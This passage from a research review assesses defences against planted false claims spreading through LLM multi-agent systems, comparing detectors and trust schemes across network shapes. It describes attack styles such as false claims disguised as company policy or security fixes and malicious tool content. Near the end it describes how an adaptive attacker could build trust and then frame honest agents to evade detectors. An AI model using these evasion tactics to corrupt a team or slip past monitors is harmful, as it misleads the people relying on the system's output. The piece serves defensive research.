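The researchers report that the defence kept the planted error out of the final result in 89% of runs in fast mode and 94% in strict mode, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own output. These averages include attacks that inserted a false claim without disguise, most of which failed even without the defence. The other attacks presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix. Against those, self-review succeeded in an average of 6% of runs, fast mode in 86% and strict mode in 93%.

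| Framework and topology | Self-review | Fast mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, chain | 12% | 93% | 98% |
| AutoGen, complete network | 5% | 98% | 100% |
| LangGraph, star | 1% | 68% | 81% |

The star was the hardest topology to protect, perhaps because one missed claim at the hub reaches every worker. But the comparison used only one framework per topology, so the software could also be responsible. Without a defence, disguised attacks succeeded in at least 98% of runs in LangGraph and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI, even though both use a star.

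More checking did not always help. When an attack on general-knowledge tasks in LangGraph was disguised as an urgent security fix, the defense succeeded in 82.5% of runs in fast mode and 45% in strict mode. One possible reason is that the strict mode's verifier, which used GPT-4o-mini, confirmed some false claims. The system would then have treated those claims as trusted, whereas the fast mode would have left a warning attached to them.

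The researchers also tested versions of the defence with parts removed. A version that detected false claims but did not block them protected the final result in only 3% of runs, about the same as with no defence.

### Turning graphs into paths, and lowering trust

Yang and colleagues describe other defences that change who influences whom. One group uses topology linearisation, which converts a network into a chain. If a claim crosses one link per round, converting a six-agent complete network into a chain would delay a claim that starts at one end by up to four rounds. But each agent would then have messages from only one or two others to compare, and agents in the experiments described earlier were easiest to mislead when they read a single corrupted message. Linearisation therefore seems better suited to giving a detector time to work than to replacing it.

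DynaTrust, A-Trust and Ev-Trust keep the links but adjust each agent's influence based on its past interactions or signals in its messages. This is gentler than cutting a link because an honest agent that looks suspicious loses some influence but can still speak and regain trust.

How much it helps to reduce an attacker's weight depends on the topology. Suppose agents give all their peers equal weight, and a defence then cuts the attacker's weight to a quarter. In a six-agent complete network, the attacker's share of each honest agent's attention to peers falls from 20% to about 6% (0.25/4.25). For the attacker's neighbours in a ring, it falls from 50% to 20%. If the attacker is the hub of a star, its share stays at 100% because the outer agents have no other peers. To reduce the attacker's influence, they would have to give more weight to their own views.

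A language model also can't read a message at a quarter of its normal weight, so the system has to turn the weight into something the model can use, such as a warning label or a smaller share of a vote. If trust depends on agreeing with the majority, the agents that are right will lose trust once most of the team is wrong.

### False alarms and attackers who adapt

Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy in one test and mostly over 75% in another. If this accuracy counts all agents, it is a poor measure of false alarms. In a team of eight with one attacker, a detector that never flagged anyone would classify 87.5% of agents correctly.

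Suppose a detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 10% of honest agents in each round. In a team of six with one attacker, it flags at least one honest agent in 41% of rounds. In a team of twenty with one attacker, it flags an average of 1.9 honest agents and 0.9 attackers per round, so about two thirds of the agents it silences are honest.

The damage from silencing an agent by mistake depends on its position in the network. In a six-agent complete network, every other agent loses one of its five peers. Silencing an agent in the middle of a chain stops all messages between the two sides, and silencing the hub of a star leaves the outer agents with no one to exchange messages with. False alarms therefore do the least damage in a complete network, but the detector also has the least time to act there. A chain gives the detector more time, but each false alarm does more damage.

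Some defences made results worse. In all four topologies, malicious tool content compromised more Claude 3.5 Haiku agents with G-Safeguard than without it. In the star, for example, the share rose from 17% to 25%. Zhou and colleagues tested another defence, AgentXposed, in a "kick" mode that presumably removes suspects. It raised the share of wrong agents from 18.0% to 35.7% in mathematics with GPT-4o-mini. Removing honest agents could explain such results, but a milder mode that only guides suspects also raised the share, to 26.7%.

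The detectors had an advantage in these tests because they faced the kinds of attack they were trained on. G-Safeguard's results on chains, trees and stars, and on models other than GPT-4o-mini, suggest that it can handle some changes in the network and the agents, but they do not show that it can handle a new style of attack. INFA-Guard also depends on labelled examples, which its developers acknowledge may be scarce in other settings.

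An attacker that knows about the defence could give correct answers until it gains trust, or make each message look harmless on its own. It could also try to get honest agents flagged so that the defence silences them. *From Spark to Fire* explicitly excludes attackers that adapt during a run. Its measure of success also counts only whether the final result contains the planted error, so a defence that blocked every message could get a perfect score even if the team finished no work.

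Newer systems use more detailed evidence. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues argue that earlier graph-based detectors depend too much on the overall meaning of sentences and overlook individual words. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) models the conversation as a graph that changes over time, to detect accidental errors as well as planted ones. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues) scores the risk of individual links as well as agents, which could let a defence cut one dangerous link without silencing an agent.

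Even a correct and timely cut doesn't remove what has already entered agents' memories, shared files or finished work. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment. In *From Spark to Fire*, intervening at the second message step left one round of contaminated material to correct, while intervening at the sixth left almost four. Some increase is inevitable when the error has longer to spread, so these counts are a rough measure of how much there is to undo, not of how often late corrections fail.
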